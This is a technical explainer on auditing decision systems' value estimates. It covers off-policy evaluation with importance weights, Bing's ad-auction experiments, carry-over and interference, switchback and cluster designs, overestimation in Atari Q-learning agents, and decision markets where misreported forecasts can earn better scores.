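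They also trained policies on about a month of records from Kuaishou, a video app, and estimated the policies' value over the following month. The reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by its length. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Training method | Mean value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPFV, tuned time feature | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
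| Reward model alone | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust, ignoring time | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Inverse-probability, ignoring time | 1.02 | 0.70 |

Shimizu and colleagues describe the OPFV policies as much better than those from existing methods, but the evidence is weak. The tuned version beat the reward model by 0.19, but if the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.22. The values are also estimates, averaged over three off-policy methods. The test compares the policies each method learned, so it doesn't measure how accurately any of the methods forecasts a value.

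An auditor can check a forecasting method by pretending the log ended earlier. In the ten-day shop log, the auditor could fit the straight line to the first seven days and compare its forecasts with the weighted estimates for the last three. Each of those daily estimates has a standard error of about 0.05, so the test would detect only large mistakes. A method that fails the test is a poor choice for next month, but passing doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because the pattern may break after the log ends. If the shop keeps randomising, the auditor can measure next month's average error once the month is over.

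## Bing's advertising auctions: outcomes that depend on other decisions

A system's decisions can also change the conditions it works in, as when the robot wears out its motors by running. In search advertising, each page of results can affect what the user clicks on later and how much advertisers bid. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) estimated how changes to Bing's auction rules would affect clicks and revenue. Their estimates left out how users and advertisers would react, so they also proposed a way to predict advertisers' responses.

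### Randomising the reserve price

Each time someone searches, Bing runs an auction for the advertising space on the results page. A statistical model estimates the probability that the user will click on each ad, and the system multiplies this by the advertiser's bid to get a score. An ad can appear in the mainline, the most prominent part of the page, only if its score reaches a minimum called the reserve. Other ads may go in the sidebar, where fewer people notice them.

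For each page in the experiment, the system multiplied all the mainline reserves by a random number m. It drew m from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1, so that about 95 per cent of the draws fell between 0.5 and 1.7. The log covered 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate what would have happened with higher or lower reserves, Bottou and colleagues gave each page the weight

w = density of m under the new setting / density of m under the old setting.

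This is the usual importance weight, with densities in place of probabilities because m can take any positive value. If the new setting lowers the reserves by 18 per cent on average, a page with m = 0.7 gets a weight of about 1.6 and a page with m = 1.3 gets a weight of about 0.4.

A second group of pages, equal in size, had reserves about 18 per cent lower during the same five weeks. The weighted estimates closely matched the mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page measured in this group, though the paper shows this only in graphs. Compared with the unmodified system, the randomisation slightly increased the number of mainline ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

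An auditor could use the same log to check the click model. The random reserves move some ads in and out of the mainline, so the log would include clicks on ads in positions where the system seldom puts them.

### Sampling noise and unexplored settings

The log provides less information about settings further from the logged one. The 22 million pages have an effective sample size of about 14 million for an 18 per cent cut in the reserves, about 106,000 for a 50 per cent cut, and less than one page for a 75 per cent cut.

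Bottou and colleagues dealt with very large weights by setting every weight above a limit R to zero. They then calculated an outer interval, which covers the sampling noise in the resulting weighted average, and an inner interval, which covers the part of the new setting that the limit removed. If the reward lies between 0 and M, and the weights average W after this change, the removed part would add between 0 and M(1 − W) to the estimate.

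If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the estimate is 0.30 with a margin of 0.02 for noise, and the remaining weights average 0.90, the true value should lie between 0.28 and 0.42. Four times as much data would narrow this only to 0.29 to 0.41, because most of the width comes from settings that the experiment hardly explored. To narrow it much further, the engineers would need to spread the random reserves more widely. The researchers set R to the fifth-largest weight in the log, although the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data.

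The same log can also be used to explore more settings. Users see the ads but not the reserve, so different values of m that produce the same ads should produce the same clicks. The weight can therefore be calculated from the probabilities of the displayed ads instead of the densities of m. For example, if no ads are eligible for a page, the reserve makes no difference and the weight is 1. This method greatly narrowed the inner interval for clicks. For revenue, the weight must also account for the prices of the clicked ads, because these depend on the scores.

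### Reactions outside the page

These estimates assume that users and advertisers don't react to the new reserves. Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption, and their comparison with the second group can't test it. They assigned page views to groups without regard to who was searching, so one person's searches could get the normal reserves one time and lower ones the next. Advertisers also bid in the same market throughout. If Bing lowered the reserves everywhere, users and advertisers might behave differently.

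Advertisers may change their bids when they get more clicks or pay different prices. They may also run out of money. If an advertiser can afford 100 clicks a day and a change brings those clicks by noon, its ad won't appear on any page that afternoon. Users can also learn to ignore ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people's willingness to click on Google's search ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on before. Google used the findings when it halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

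Carry-over is an effect of earlier actions on later contexts or rewards, as when a user ignores today's ads because of those shown last month. Interference is an effect of an action taken for one person or unit on the outcome of another, as can happen when two advertisers compete in one auction. A shared budget can produce both, since one user's click in the morning can change what another user sees in the afternoon.

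Basse, Azari Soufiani and Lambert (2016), in *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments*, give an example of interference without any carry-over. Four advertisers would each bid 6 under a new rule and 5 under the old one, and the winner pays its bid. Switching everyone to the new rule would therefore raise revenue by 1. But suppose the experiment tosses a separate coin for each advertiser. Someone with the new rule wins unless all four get the old one, so the new rule appears to earn almost all the revenue. The inverse-probability estimator doubles each payment, because each rule had a probability of one half, and the expected effect comes out at

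2 × 6 × 15/16 − 2 × 5 × 1/16 ≈ 10.6.

The bias is 9.6 by Basse and colleagues' formula, but they report 4.3 because their worked calculation leaves out the doubling that the formula requires. With either figure, most of the apparent gain is revenue that one advertiser has taken from another.

*Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites an analysis of an eBay email campaign in which ignoring interference exaggerated the campaign's effect by about a factor of two.

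### Correct weights and the wrong sign

Carry-over can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose a website tosses a fair coin to decide whether each page shows few or many ads. Showing many ads raises the expected reward on the current page by 0.10 but lowers it on the next page by 0.20.

| Previous page | Few ads now | Many ads now |
|---|---|---|
| Few ads | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Many ads | 0.30 | 0.40 |

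A site that always showed many ads would earn 0.40 per page, and one that always showed few would earn 0.50. The weighted average reward from the log reverses this ranking, giving 0.50 for "always many" and 0.40 for "always few", because half of all logged pages follow a page with many ads, however the coin lands for the current page. This error occurs even though every weight is correct, and a longer log would not remove it.

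The mistake would remain even if the agent took the previous page into account and predicted all four numbers in the table exactly. The audit would correctly find no error, but averaging the agent's predictions over the logged contexts would still favour many ads. That average is misleading because a permanent change of policy would alter how often each context arises.

Interference can have the same effect. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, consider a platform that tests a higher price on some of its products. Customers switch to the cheaper ones, so the higher price may appear to reduce profits even though raising every price would have increased them. Their model, calibrated to published estimates from Airbnb markets in large US cities, predicts that all of these markets are susceptible to this reversal when a test randomises by listing. They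 also cite work on recommendation algorithms in which two versions learned from shared data, which could also reverse the sign of the estimated difference.

### The one-step error

The proof that the audit is unbiased takes everything before the current draw as given, so it still holds when earlier actions affect later rewards. What the audit estimates is the average over the logged rounds of

Σₐ π(a | xₜ) · [ qₜ(xₜ, a) − μₜ(xₜ, a) ],

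where μₜ is the expected reward given the current context and action and everything that had happened before round t. This is the one-step error. At each round, it asks how wrong the agent's estimates would have been if the target policy had taken over for that decision alone, after the history that the logging policy actually produced. It doesn't give the error that would have resulted if the system had followed the target policy throughout.

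Suppose the agent in the example ignores the previous page and predicts 0.50 for many ads and 0.40 for few. The average one-step error is zero under either fixed policy. But the prediction of 0.50 would be 0.10 too high if the site always showed many ads, and the prediction of 0.40 would be 0.10 too low if it always showed few.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow contexts and rewards to depend on past contexts but not on past actions. If the log meets this condition, a different policy would have had the same sequence of contexts and the same expected rewards, so the one-step average also describes following that policy throughout. Adding the previous page's ads to the context doesn't satisfy the condition, because those ads result from an earlier action.

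If the condition fails, the auditor should report the one-step average with intervals that allow for changing values, because carry-over can change the value in every round. In the example, the expected reward for showing many ads alternates between 0.60 and 0.40, depending on the previous page.

When the system makes decisions for several people at once and draws each person's action independently, the audit averages over what everyone else received under the logging policy. If the system draws the actions together, one person's action may be correlated with what others received, and the result then mixes that action's own effect with the effects of the others' actions.

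None of this matters under outcome performativity, where a decision affects a person's outcome but not who arrives. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives the example of a school that predicts which pupils may fail to graduate and offers them help. The prediction can change a pupil's chance of graduating, but not the test scores already on record.

### Bottou's equilibrium analysis

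Bottou and colleagues account for advertisers' reactions by asking how a small change to the auction would have affected the results if advertisers had already adjusted to it before the log began. They assume that the search engine changes its settings slowly enough for the market to stay in equilibrium, where no advertiser could gain by changing its own bid.

Each advertiser chooses the bid that maximises VY − Z, where V is the value of a click to the advertiser, Y the expected number of clicks, and Z their expected total cost. At the best bid, a small increase would bring in clicks worth exactly what they cost. This gives

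V = (change in Z per unit of bid) / (change in Y per unit of bid).

If a slightly higher bid would bring ten more clicks and cost 15 dollars more in total, a click must be worth about 1.50 dollars to the advertiser, which is the extra cost divided by the extra clicks. The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its equilibrium condition implies cost over clicks.

The search engine can't simply randomise the bids to measure these changes, because advertisers expect prices based on their bids. But an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its estimated click probability, so multiplying the click estimate by a random factor selects the same ads as multiplying the bid by the same factor. The search engine can therefore charge prices as if it had changed the click estimate and analyse the data as if it had changed the bid.

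Once the analyst knows the click values, they can use the equilibrium conditions, which form a set of linear equations, to predict how each bid would respond to a small change in the auction. The total effect of the change is its effect with bids held fixed, plus each bid's response multiplied by the effect of a one-unit change in that bid. Suppose a slightly higher reserve would raise revenue by 4 units if bids stayed the same. If it also led an advertiser to lower a bid by 2 cents, and each cent reduced revenue by 3 units, revenue would fall by 2 units overall.

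The method relies on the strong assumptions that advertisers know how many clicks each bid would bring and what those clicks would cost, and that they choose the most profitable bid. Bottou and colleagues doubt that advertisers know this much, but argue that active advertisers have probably tried small changes and settled on bids that work well. The theory also assumes a well-behaved profit function, so that only one equilibrium exists.

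Some advertisers don't fit the model. If an ad never appears, the log can't be used to estimate what a click is worth to the advertiser. If an advertiser bids so high that small changes make no difference, the equation for V fails, and imposing a maximum bid would give only a lower limit on V. The analysis also omits advertisers who might enter the market after the change. The profit formula has no budget term, so it doesn't describe an advertiser who wants more clicks but has run out of money.

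The researchers suggest adding similar equations for users, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet carried out the full programme, and they report no test of the equilibrium predictions. The method therefore has much less evidence behind it than the page-level estimates. It also covers only small changes, so it can suggest which way to move a setting but can't predict the result of a large change.

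Later methods use similar small experiments in simpler markets. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) studies platforms where suppliers affect one another only through a few totals, such as overall supply. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) adds small random changes to individual prices and shrinks these changes as the sample grows, so that they don't disturb the market price in the limit.

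### Randomising by time block

A company can avoid having to predict the reactions by applying one policy to the whole system for a while, then choosing again at random. This design, called a switchback experiment, avoids interference between people under different policies at the same time. Researchers used it in the 1930s and 1940s to compare diets for dairy cows.

Randomising in blocks also provides far more data on following one policy for a long time. Suppose the website tosses a coin for every page to choose between few and many ads. The probability that it shows many ads on ten given pages in a row is 1/1,024, so an analyst estimating the effect of the whole sequence would have to give it a weight of 1,024. If the website instead tosses one coin for each block of ten pages, the probability is 1/2 and the weight is 2.

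Carry-over still affects the start of each block. In the example, the first page depends on the previous block's policy, while the other nine reflect the current one. The estimated effect of showing many ads is −0.08, much closer to the true −0.10 than the +0.10 from tossing a coin for every page. Leaving out the first page of each block gives exactly −0.10.

In most real systems, carry-over fades gradually. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, assume that the influence of past actions decays at least exponentially. Longer blocks reduce the bias from carry-over but leave fewer blocks to compare. For an experiment of length T, they find that the error of an ordinary switchback can't shrink faster than 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Discarding a suitable number of observations after each switch improves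 the rate to √(log T / T), close to the rate possible without carry-over.

The analyst doesn't need to observe the state of the system. Hu and Wager consider this an advantage in markets such as ride-hailing, where the state includes every driver's location and plans. But the method fails if effects accumulate or persist. Its result also applies only to the period of the experiment, so a December trial doesn't show what the policy would do in July.

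Measuring user learning requires very long blocks, because ads change users' habits over weeks. Six monthly blocks, three for each policy, can occur in only 20 orders. Even if the policy had no effect, the most extreme result would arise one time in twenty, however many million pages the log contained. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) also discusses the problem of having few independent assignments, and its test for effects requires the analyst to specify correctly how long carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of experiments to determine that duration.

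If the carry-over stays within each user, the company can give every user a separate schedule and get many more assignments. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops a design of this kind for online items. But separate schedules don't solve the problem of advertising budgets that cover all users.

### Randomising by cluster

A cluster is a group of units that affect one another but not other groups. In the auction with four advertisers, the cluster is the search query. If one coin toss assigns all four advertisers to the same rule, the expected estimate is 6 − 5 = 1, which is correct. Basse and colleagues prove that randomising by query gives unbiased estimates of changes that affect only bids, provided that either no advertiser has a limited budget or every advertiser has one and spends all of it.

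Limited budgets cause more trouble when the change affects how quickly the system spends them, because queries under both rules draw on the same money. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) calls the result cannibalisation bias. The rule that attracts more spending looks better partly because it leaves less money for the other. Giving each rule its own share of every budget greatly reduced the bias in Basse and colleagues' simulations, but didn't remove it.

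Splitting budgets can also make them too small for a useful test. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (Liao, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that Meta has used, which divides the advertising market into submarkets and runs a separate budget-split test in each. Some interference between submarkets remains, and the researchers correct for the main part of it with a model of the market.

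In existing logs, each member of a cluster may have been randomised separately. If a cluster has five members, each assigned by a fair coin, evaluating a policy that treats all five requires a weight of 2⁵ = 32 on the clusters where everyone happened to receive treatment. Zhang and Imai (2023), in *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference*, assume that each person's outcome is the sum of separate effects from each cluster member's treatment. An analyst can then weight each cluster by 1 + Σ(wⱼ − 1), where wⱼ is the weight for member j. In this example, that lowers the largest weight from 32 to 6.

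The assumption wouldn't hold for the auction, because the first advertiser to bid 6 raises revenue by 1 and the others then add nothing. Clusters are also hard to define when a few large advertisers bid on almost every kind of query, and larger clusters leave fewer to randomise.

### Modelling the state or limiting the claim

Another option is to record what past actions have changed, such as how many ads a user has recently seen or how much of a budget remains. In the example of the website that shows few or many ads, the auditor could estimate the four rewards in the table from the log, then calculate how often each row would arise under a new policy. This gives the correct answer only if the recorded state includes everything from past actions that affects later rewards. If the effect of an ad lasted for 50 pages, a record of only the previous page would give the wrong answer. The forecasting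 method of Chandak and colleagues uses past performance instead of a record of the state.

When none of these repairs is practical, the auditor can limit the claim to the one-step error. For Bing's click model, that would mean reporting how accurate its predictions were given the bids, budgets and user habits of the logging period. This can still help find faults in the model, but it is weak evidence for a permanent change of policy.

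The one-step estimate can have the wrong sign even for a small policy change. If the website raised the probability of showing many ads from 0.5 to 0.6, the estimate would predict a gain of 0.01 per page, but the long-run result would be a loss of 0.01 per page.

Bottou and colleagues recommend tracking other measures that might reveal such harm, such as human ratings of the ads' relevance. When they tuned Bing's auction with a separate log of 12 million pages, they maximised the ads' estimated value to advertisers instead of Bing's revenue, and limited the average number of mainline ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien used experiments designed to detect changes in users' habits to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements.

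## Atari agents: estimates of long-run return

Many learning agents estimate the total reward that will follow each action, because an action can affect later rewards as well as the next one. Researchers often study these estimates on Atari 2600 video games. The agent sees the screen and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions about 15 times a second, and it may lose a life long after the mistake that caused the loss.

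The expected total is the action-value:

Q_π(s, a) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ].

Here s is the state (the last few screen images), a is the action, and π is the policy the agent follows for every later action. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, the usual setting for these games, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37 per cent of its size. The signed error of an estimate therefore depends on both the action and how the agent plays afterwards.

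### Predictions and returns in 49 games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared such estimates with the returns agents actually obtained. They studied DQN, a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs a value for each action. They trained it on each game for 200 million frames, or about a week. At regular intervals, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest action-value it estimated in each state. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted returns that followed each state. If the estimates had been unbiased, the two averages would have matched at the end of training.

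DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, but the paper shows the size of the error for only six, and only as curves. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose. In Pong, the agent slightly overestimated its returns but still played optimally.

The researchers then changed one part of the learning rule and kept the other settings the same. The new agent, Double DQN, estimated long-run return much more accurately. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, its median score was 115, against 94 for DQN. When each game began from a position in a human expert's play, the medians were 88 for Double DQN and 48 for DQN. This is good evidence that the overestimation was harming play, at least in some games.

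### Why the highest estimate is too high

DQN learns partly from its own later estimates, which is known as bootstrapping. After an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its estimate for that action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all the actions available in s′.

Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the agent's estimate for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 in three cases out of four, so it averages 10.5. With m equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −1 and +1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for 18. If one action were worth 15 and the others 10, errors of this size could never change which action had the highest estimate, and that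 estimate would be unbiased.

Bootstrapping passes an overestimate back to earlier states. If taking the maximum adds 0.1 in every state and the discount factor is 0.99, the overestimate e settles where e = 0.99(e + 0.1), which gives e = 9.9.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates. It uses one to choose the action and the other to value it, so a lucky error in the first set doesn't carry over into the value. Suppose the actions are worth 10 and 11, again with errors of 1 in either direction. The highest estimate in a single set averages 11.25. With two independent sets, choosing with the first set gives the worse action a quarter of the time, and the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 10.75. This matches the average return from those choices but is below the 11 available from the better action, so Double Q-learning can underestimate the best possible value.

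Double DQN approximates the second set with an older copy of the network, which DQN already keeps. The copy shares many of the network's errors, so the correction is incomplete.

### Findings since 2015

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated returns in 56 of 57 games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. To measure the error, they let the agent play, nearly always taking its highest-valued action, and compared its estimate for every action in the completed episodes with the discounted return that followed. Returns from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards, so an auditor should calculate confidence intervals using the episode as the unit of analysis.

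Their own method trains two sets of estimates that learn from each other. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Giving each set its own network reduced the estimates further, often below the true returns, but the agents then played somewhat worse than those whose networks shared layers. The agents whose average estimates were most accurate therefore didn't play best. *TD3*, a method for continuous actions such as steering, uses the lower of two estimates, and *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that TD3 can also underestimate returns.

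Some errors are large enough to detect without comparing the estimates with returns from play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In 61 per cent of the runs that used plain Q-learning, without the older copy of the network, some estimate exceeded this limit. Estimates often passed a million before falling back below 100.

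The maximum may not be the only cause of overestimation. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action on both the current screen and the next, similar-looking one. The higher estimate for the next screen then raises the estimate for the current one. If a reward of 1 arrives once and nothing follows, the true value is 1, but repeated training on that step could push the estimate towards 100.

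In the game Alien, the highest-valued action on the next screen matched the action the agent had just taken more often than expected by chance. Chance alone would produce about 1.8 matches in each batch of 32 steps, and the counts were consistently higher. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same action may really be best on two nearly identical screens.

Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint actions. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper limit on the bias from taking the maximum. This limit grows with the square root of the number of agents, so four times as many agents would double the limit.

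### Testing the actions an agent avoids

Near-greedy play mostly tests the actions the agent prefers. Nagarajan and colleagues had the agent choose at random on 0.1 per cent of steps. In a phase of 125,000 steps, it would take each of the other 17 actions only about seven times across all states, so the average error would barely change if the agent badly undervalued one of them.

An auditor who can run the game could test those actions as follows:

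1. Freeze the network, start a new episode, and let the agent play greedily up to a randomly chosen step.
2. Draw one of the 18 actions with equal probability, and record the agent's estimate for it.
3. Let the agent play greedily from then on.
4. Subtract the discounted return from the estimate.

Every later action follows the greedy policy, so the return is a fair sample of the action-value and needs no further weighting. With 1,800 episodes, each action gets about 100 tests. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of each action's mean return is about 1.

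The episodes should be separate from those used in training. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that returns from training episodes can share a bias with the policy that learned from them, and finds separate validation episodes more reliable.

### Weights that multiply along a path

Often the auditor has only a log of earlier play. If the agent acted at random in 5 per cent of steps, the returns in the log include the effects of later random moves, so they don't measure the value of greedy play. Importance weights can correct for this, but they have to account for every later choice.

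The probability of a path is the product of the selection probabilities and the game's own probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The game is the same under both policies, so its part cancels when the auditor divides one path's probability by the other. For the H choices after the action under test, this leaves the trajectory weight

ρ_H = Π π(aₖ | sₖ) / p(aₖ | sₖ), for k = 1 to H.

The auditor compares the estimate Q with ρ_H times the logged return. If the target policy might not take the action under test, the auditor multiplies the whole difference between the two by that action's own importance weight.

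A random choice can also land on the greedy action, so the agent takes that action with probability 0.95 + 0.05/18, or about 0.953. The probability of 100 greedy choices in a row is about 0.008, so a path of 100 greedy choices gets a weight of about 126. All other paths of that length get a weight of zero. A stretch of 100 choices lasts less than seven seconds, yet only about 79 of 10,000 logged stretches would have a nonzero weight. For 1,000 greedy choices in a row, the weight would be about 10²¹, and the log would almost certainly contain no such path.

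Per-decision weights waste less of the log. A reward can't depend on actions that come after it, so its weight needs to include only the choices made before it. The estimated return is

R₁ + γρ₁R₂ + γ²ρ₂R₃ + …

This is still unbiased, because the ratios for later choices average 1 given everything up to that reward.

| Choices before the reward | Chance that all are greedy | Weight | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
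| 10 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.089 | 11 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 126 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.00006 | 16,000 | 0.13 |

Discounting doesn't keep the variance bounded here, because the average squared weight grows by about 5 per cent per step while the squared discount shrinks by only 2 per cent. If the agent acted at random in less than about 2 per cent of steps, the variance would stay bounded however long the episode. But the log would then contain even less evidence about the actions the agent avoids.

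Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, used per-decision weights to estimate the value of a target policy in a small maze, where the true value was 3.0. The mean squared error was 9.7 with 100 logged runs and 1,661 with 200. An auditor who always answered zero would have had an error of 9.1. A few enormous weights probably caused the increase between 100 and 200 runs.

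### Weighting by state visits

Many different paths can lead to the same state. If the state includes everything from the past that affects the future, the auditor doesn't need to know which path the agent took. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The weight for each record is then

d_π(s, a) / d_p(s, a) = [ d_π(s) / d_p(s) ] · [ π(a | s) / p(a | s) ],

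and the policy's value is the weighted average reward divided by 1 − γ.

The website that tossed a coin to show few or many ads on each page illustrates the gain. Evaluating "always many" over 100 pages would require a trajectory weight of 2¹⁰⁰. But each reward depends only on the current page and the previous one. After the first page, both always have many ads under "always many", compared with a quarter of the time in the log. A page therefore gets a weight of 4 if it and the previous page both have many ads, and zero otherwise. The weighted average is 0.40 per page, which is the correct long-run value.

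A randomised log supplies the second ratio in the formula but not the first. The auditor has to estimate the first, which depends on how often the target policy would visit each state, using a model of how the game moves from state to state or some other method. Exact screens rarely recur in Atari, so the auditor also has to group similar states. If the estimated ratio is wrong, the result is biased even though the selection probabilities are right.

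Overlap must hold for states as well as actions. In the maze, the logged runs rarely reached the area where the target policy spent much of its time. State-visit weights had a mean squared error of 8.8 with 100 logged runs and 5.7 with 500, not much better than always estimating zero.

### Why consistent estimates can still be wrong

An auditor could avoid long products of weights by checking whether the estimates are consistent from one step to the next. This check uses the Bellman error, which is the difference between the estimate for an action and the expected value of the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It requires a weight for only one decision.

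True action-values satisfy this relationship exactly. If the agent's signed error is e now and e′ at the next step, the Bellman error is therefore

e − γE[e′].

Most of the error cancels if e and e′ are similar. With γ = 0.99, an agent that overestimates every action's value by 10 has a Bellman error of only 0.1. If the Bellman error is at most b in every state, the values can be wrong by up to b/(1 − γ), which is 100b here.

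The average Bellman error over a log can be much smaller than the error in the value estimates. Suppose an agent walks down a 100-step corridor, earns a reward of 1 on the last step, and predicts zero return throughout. Its Bellman error is zero on the first 99 steps and −1 on the last, an average of −0.01, but its estimates are too low by 0.63 on average. If the log stopped before the end of the corridor, the Bellman error would be zero throughout. The feedback loop that Chen and colleagues describe can also produce consistent but wrong estimates. If the agent expects 100 on both screens, the first estimate equals 1 + 0.99 × 100, even if both estimates are wrong.

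Bellman calibration, which van der Laan and Kallus proposed in December 2025, requires less than agreement in every state. It groups states by their predicted value v and requires

v(S) = E[ R + γv(S′) | v(S) ],

where S′ is the state that follows S under the target policy. True values always pass this test, but wrong ones can pass too. In the corridor, an agent that predicts about 0.50 at every position is Bellman calibrated if the log covers all positions equally. The true values rise from 0.37 to 1 and average 0.63, so the prediction is wrong even on average.

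An auditor can estimate this calibration error with one-step weights, so the estimate's sampling error doesn't compound over the horizon. But the horizon still affects what the calibration error implies about values, because van der Laan and Kallus's two-part bound on the value error multiplies both parts by 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a calibration error of 0.02 could therefore mean a value error of 2, even if relabelling the predictions could make them perfect. The factor is larger if the policy leads to states that are rare in the log.

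They also use the calibration error to correct predictions. In a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their correction reduced the calibration error by over 20 per cent, but the mean squared Bellman error hardly changed and the error in the policies' overall values fell by only about 2 per cent. The correction helped more in simulations where the learner had stopped too early, cutting the mean squared value error by about 20 per cent.

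### Adding test runs to an existing log

If a log lacks the states that matter, the auditor may be able to collect a few more runs. Li and colleagues' October 2026 proposal chooses a policy for those runs by minimising

Σ d_π(s, a)² / q(s, a),

where q is the share of the combined data, old and new, with action a in state s. The sum plays the same role for state visits as Σ π²/p does for single decisions, and it equals 1 when the data match the target policy's visits exactly.

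Suppose the target policy spends half its time in each of two areas, but 300 logged runs spent 90 per cent of their time in the first. The sum for the log alone is 2.8. Adding 100 runs of the target policy reduces it to 1.6, while spending all 100 in the second area would reduce it to 1.1. In practice a test run can't start wherever the auditor likes, so the method considers only visit patterns that some policy could produce. It collects the runs in three rounds and updates its estimates of the state visits after each.

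The researchers tested this in a driving simulator with recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The log came from human drivers, and the target policy was learned, with penalties for leaving the road or hitting something. Each drive lasted up to eight seconds. The table gives the root mean squared error of the policy's estimated value, multiplied by 100, over 50 repetitions.

| Logged drives | Test runs | Log alone | Partly random runs | Target policy's own runs | Chosen runs |
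|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 2.07 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

More human driving barely reduced the error, but 50 chosen runs cut it by about 70 per cent. The chosen runs' advantage over the target policy's own runs almost disappeared by 200 runs. With only 500 logged drives, the target policy's own runs did slightly better than the chosen runs, though the difference could be due to chance. Per-decision weights and a doubly robust estimator had errors above 10 in every setting (above 1,000 on the table's scale).

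The three methods in the table that use test runs all combine them with the log. The comparison leaves out the simpler option of running the target policy and averaging its returns without the log. That average would be unbiased without any model of state visits, so an auditor should try it before relying on the more complicated method.

The theory also does not fully cover the driving case. The error bound for continuous states assumes that the auditor grouped the states before collecting the data, but the algorithm builds the groups from the same log it uses for the estimate. The probabilities with which the human drivers chose actions were also unknown, so this audit depends on estimated visit frequencies for actions as well as states.

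## Decision markets: forecasts that influence the choice

The audits described so far take the agent's value estimates as given. But if a forecaster's pay depends on the accuracy of its forecasts, and a company uses those forecasts to choose an action, the forecaster can sometimes earn more by lying.

Suppose a company can fund one of two projects. Project A has a 0.60 chance of success and project B has a 0.05 chance, and the forecaster knows both figures. The company funds the project with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, because nobody finds out how the other project would have turned out. It uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The score is never positive, and closer to zero is better.

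If the forecaster is honest, the company funds A, and the expected score is

0.60 × ln 0.60 + 0.40 × ln 0.40 ≈ −0.67.

If the forecaster instead reports 0.04 for A and the true 0.05 for B, the company funds B, and the expected score is

0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20.

The lie improves the forecaster's score and cuts the company's chance of success from 60 to 5 per cent. The false forecast for A doesn't lower the forecaster's score because the company never checks it. Both honest forecasts are exactly right, but the one for B gets a better score because a project that almost always fails is easy to predict.

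The logarithmic score works well when no decision depends on the forecast. If the true chance of an event is μ and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is μ ln q + (1 − μ) ln(1 − q). Its slope is μ/q − (1 − μ)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = μ, so only the honest forecast maximises the expected score. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

The signed error isn't a proper score, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Reporting 0.325 for both projects would give a signed error of zero under a uniform target policy. An auditor who wants to pay for accuracy therefore needs a different measure, such as the logarithmic score.

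### The same problem in a market

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Experts take turns revising a public set of forecasts, one for each action, and the decision maker then chooses an action based on the final forecasts. Each expert's pay depends on how much their revision improved the previous forecast. In Hanson's version, the market for any action not taken is void.

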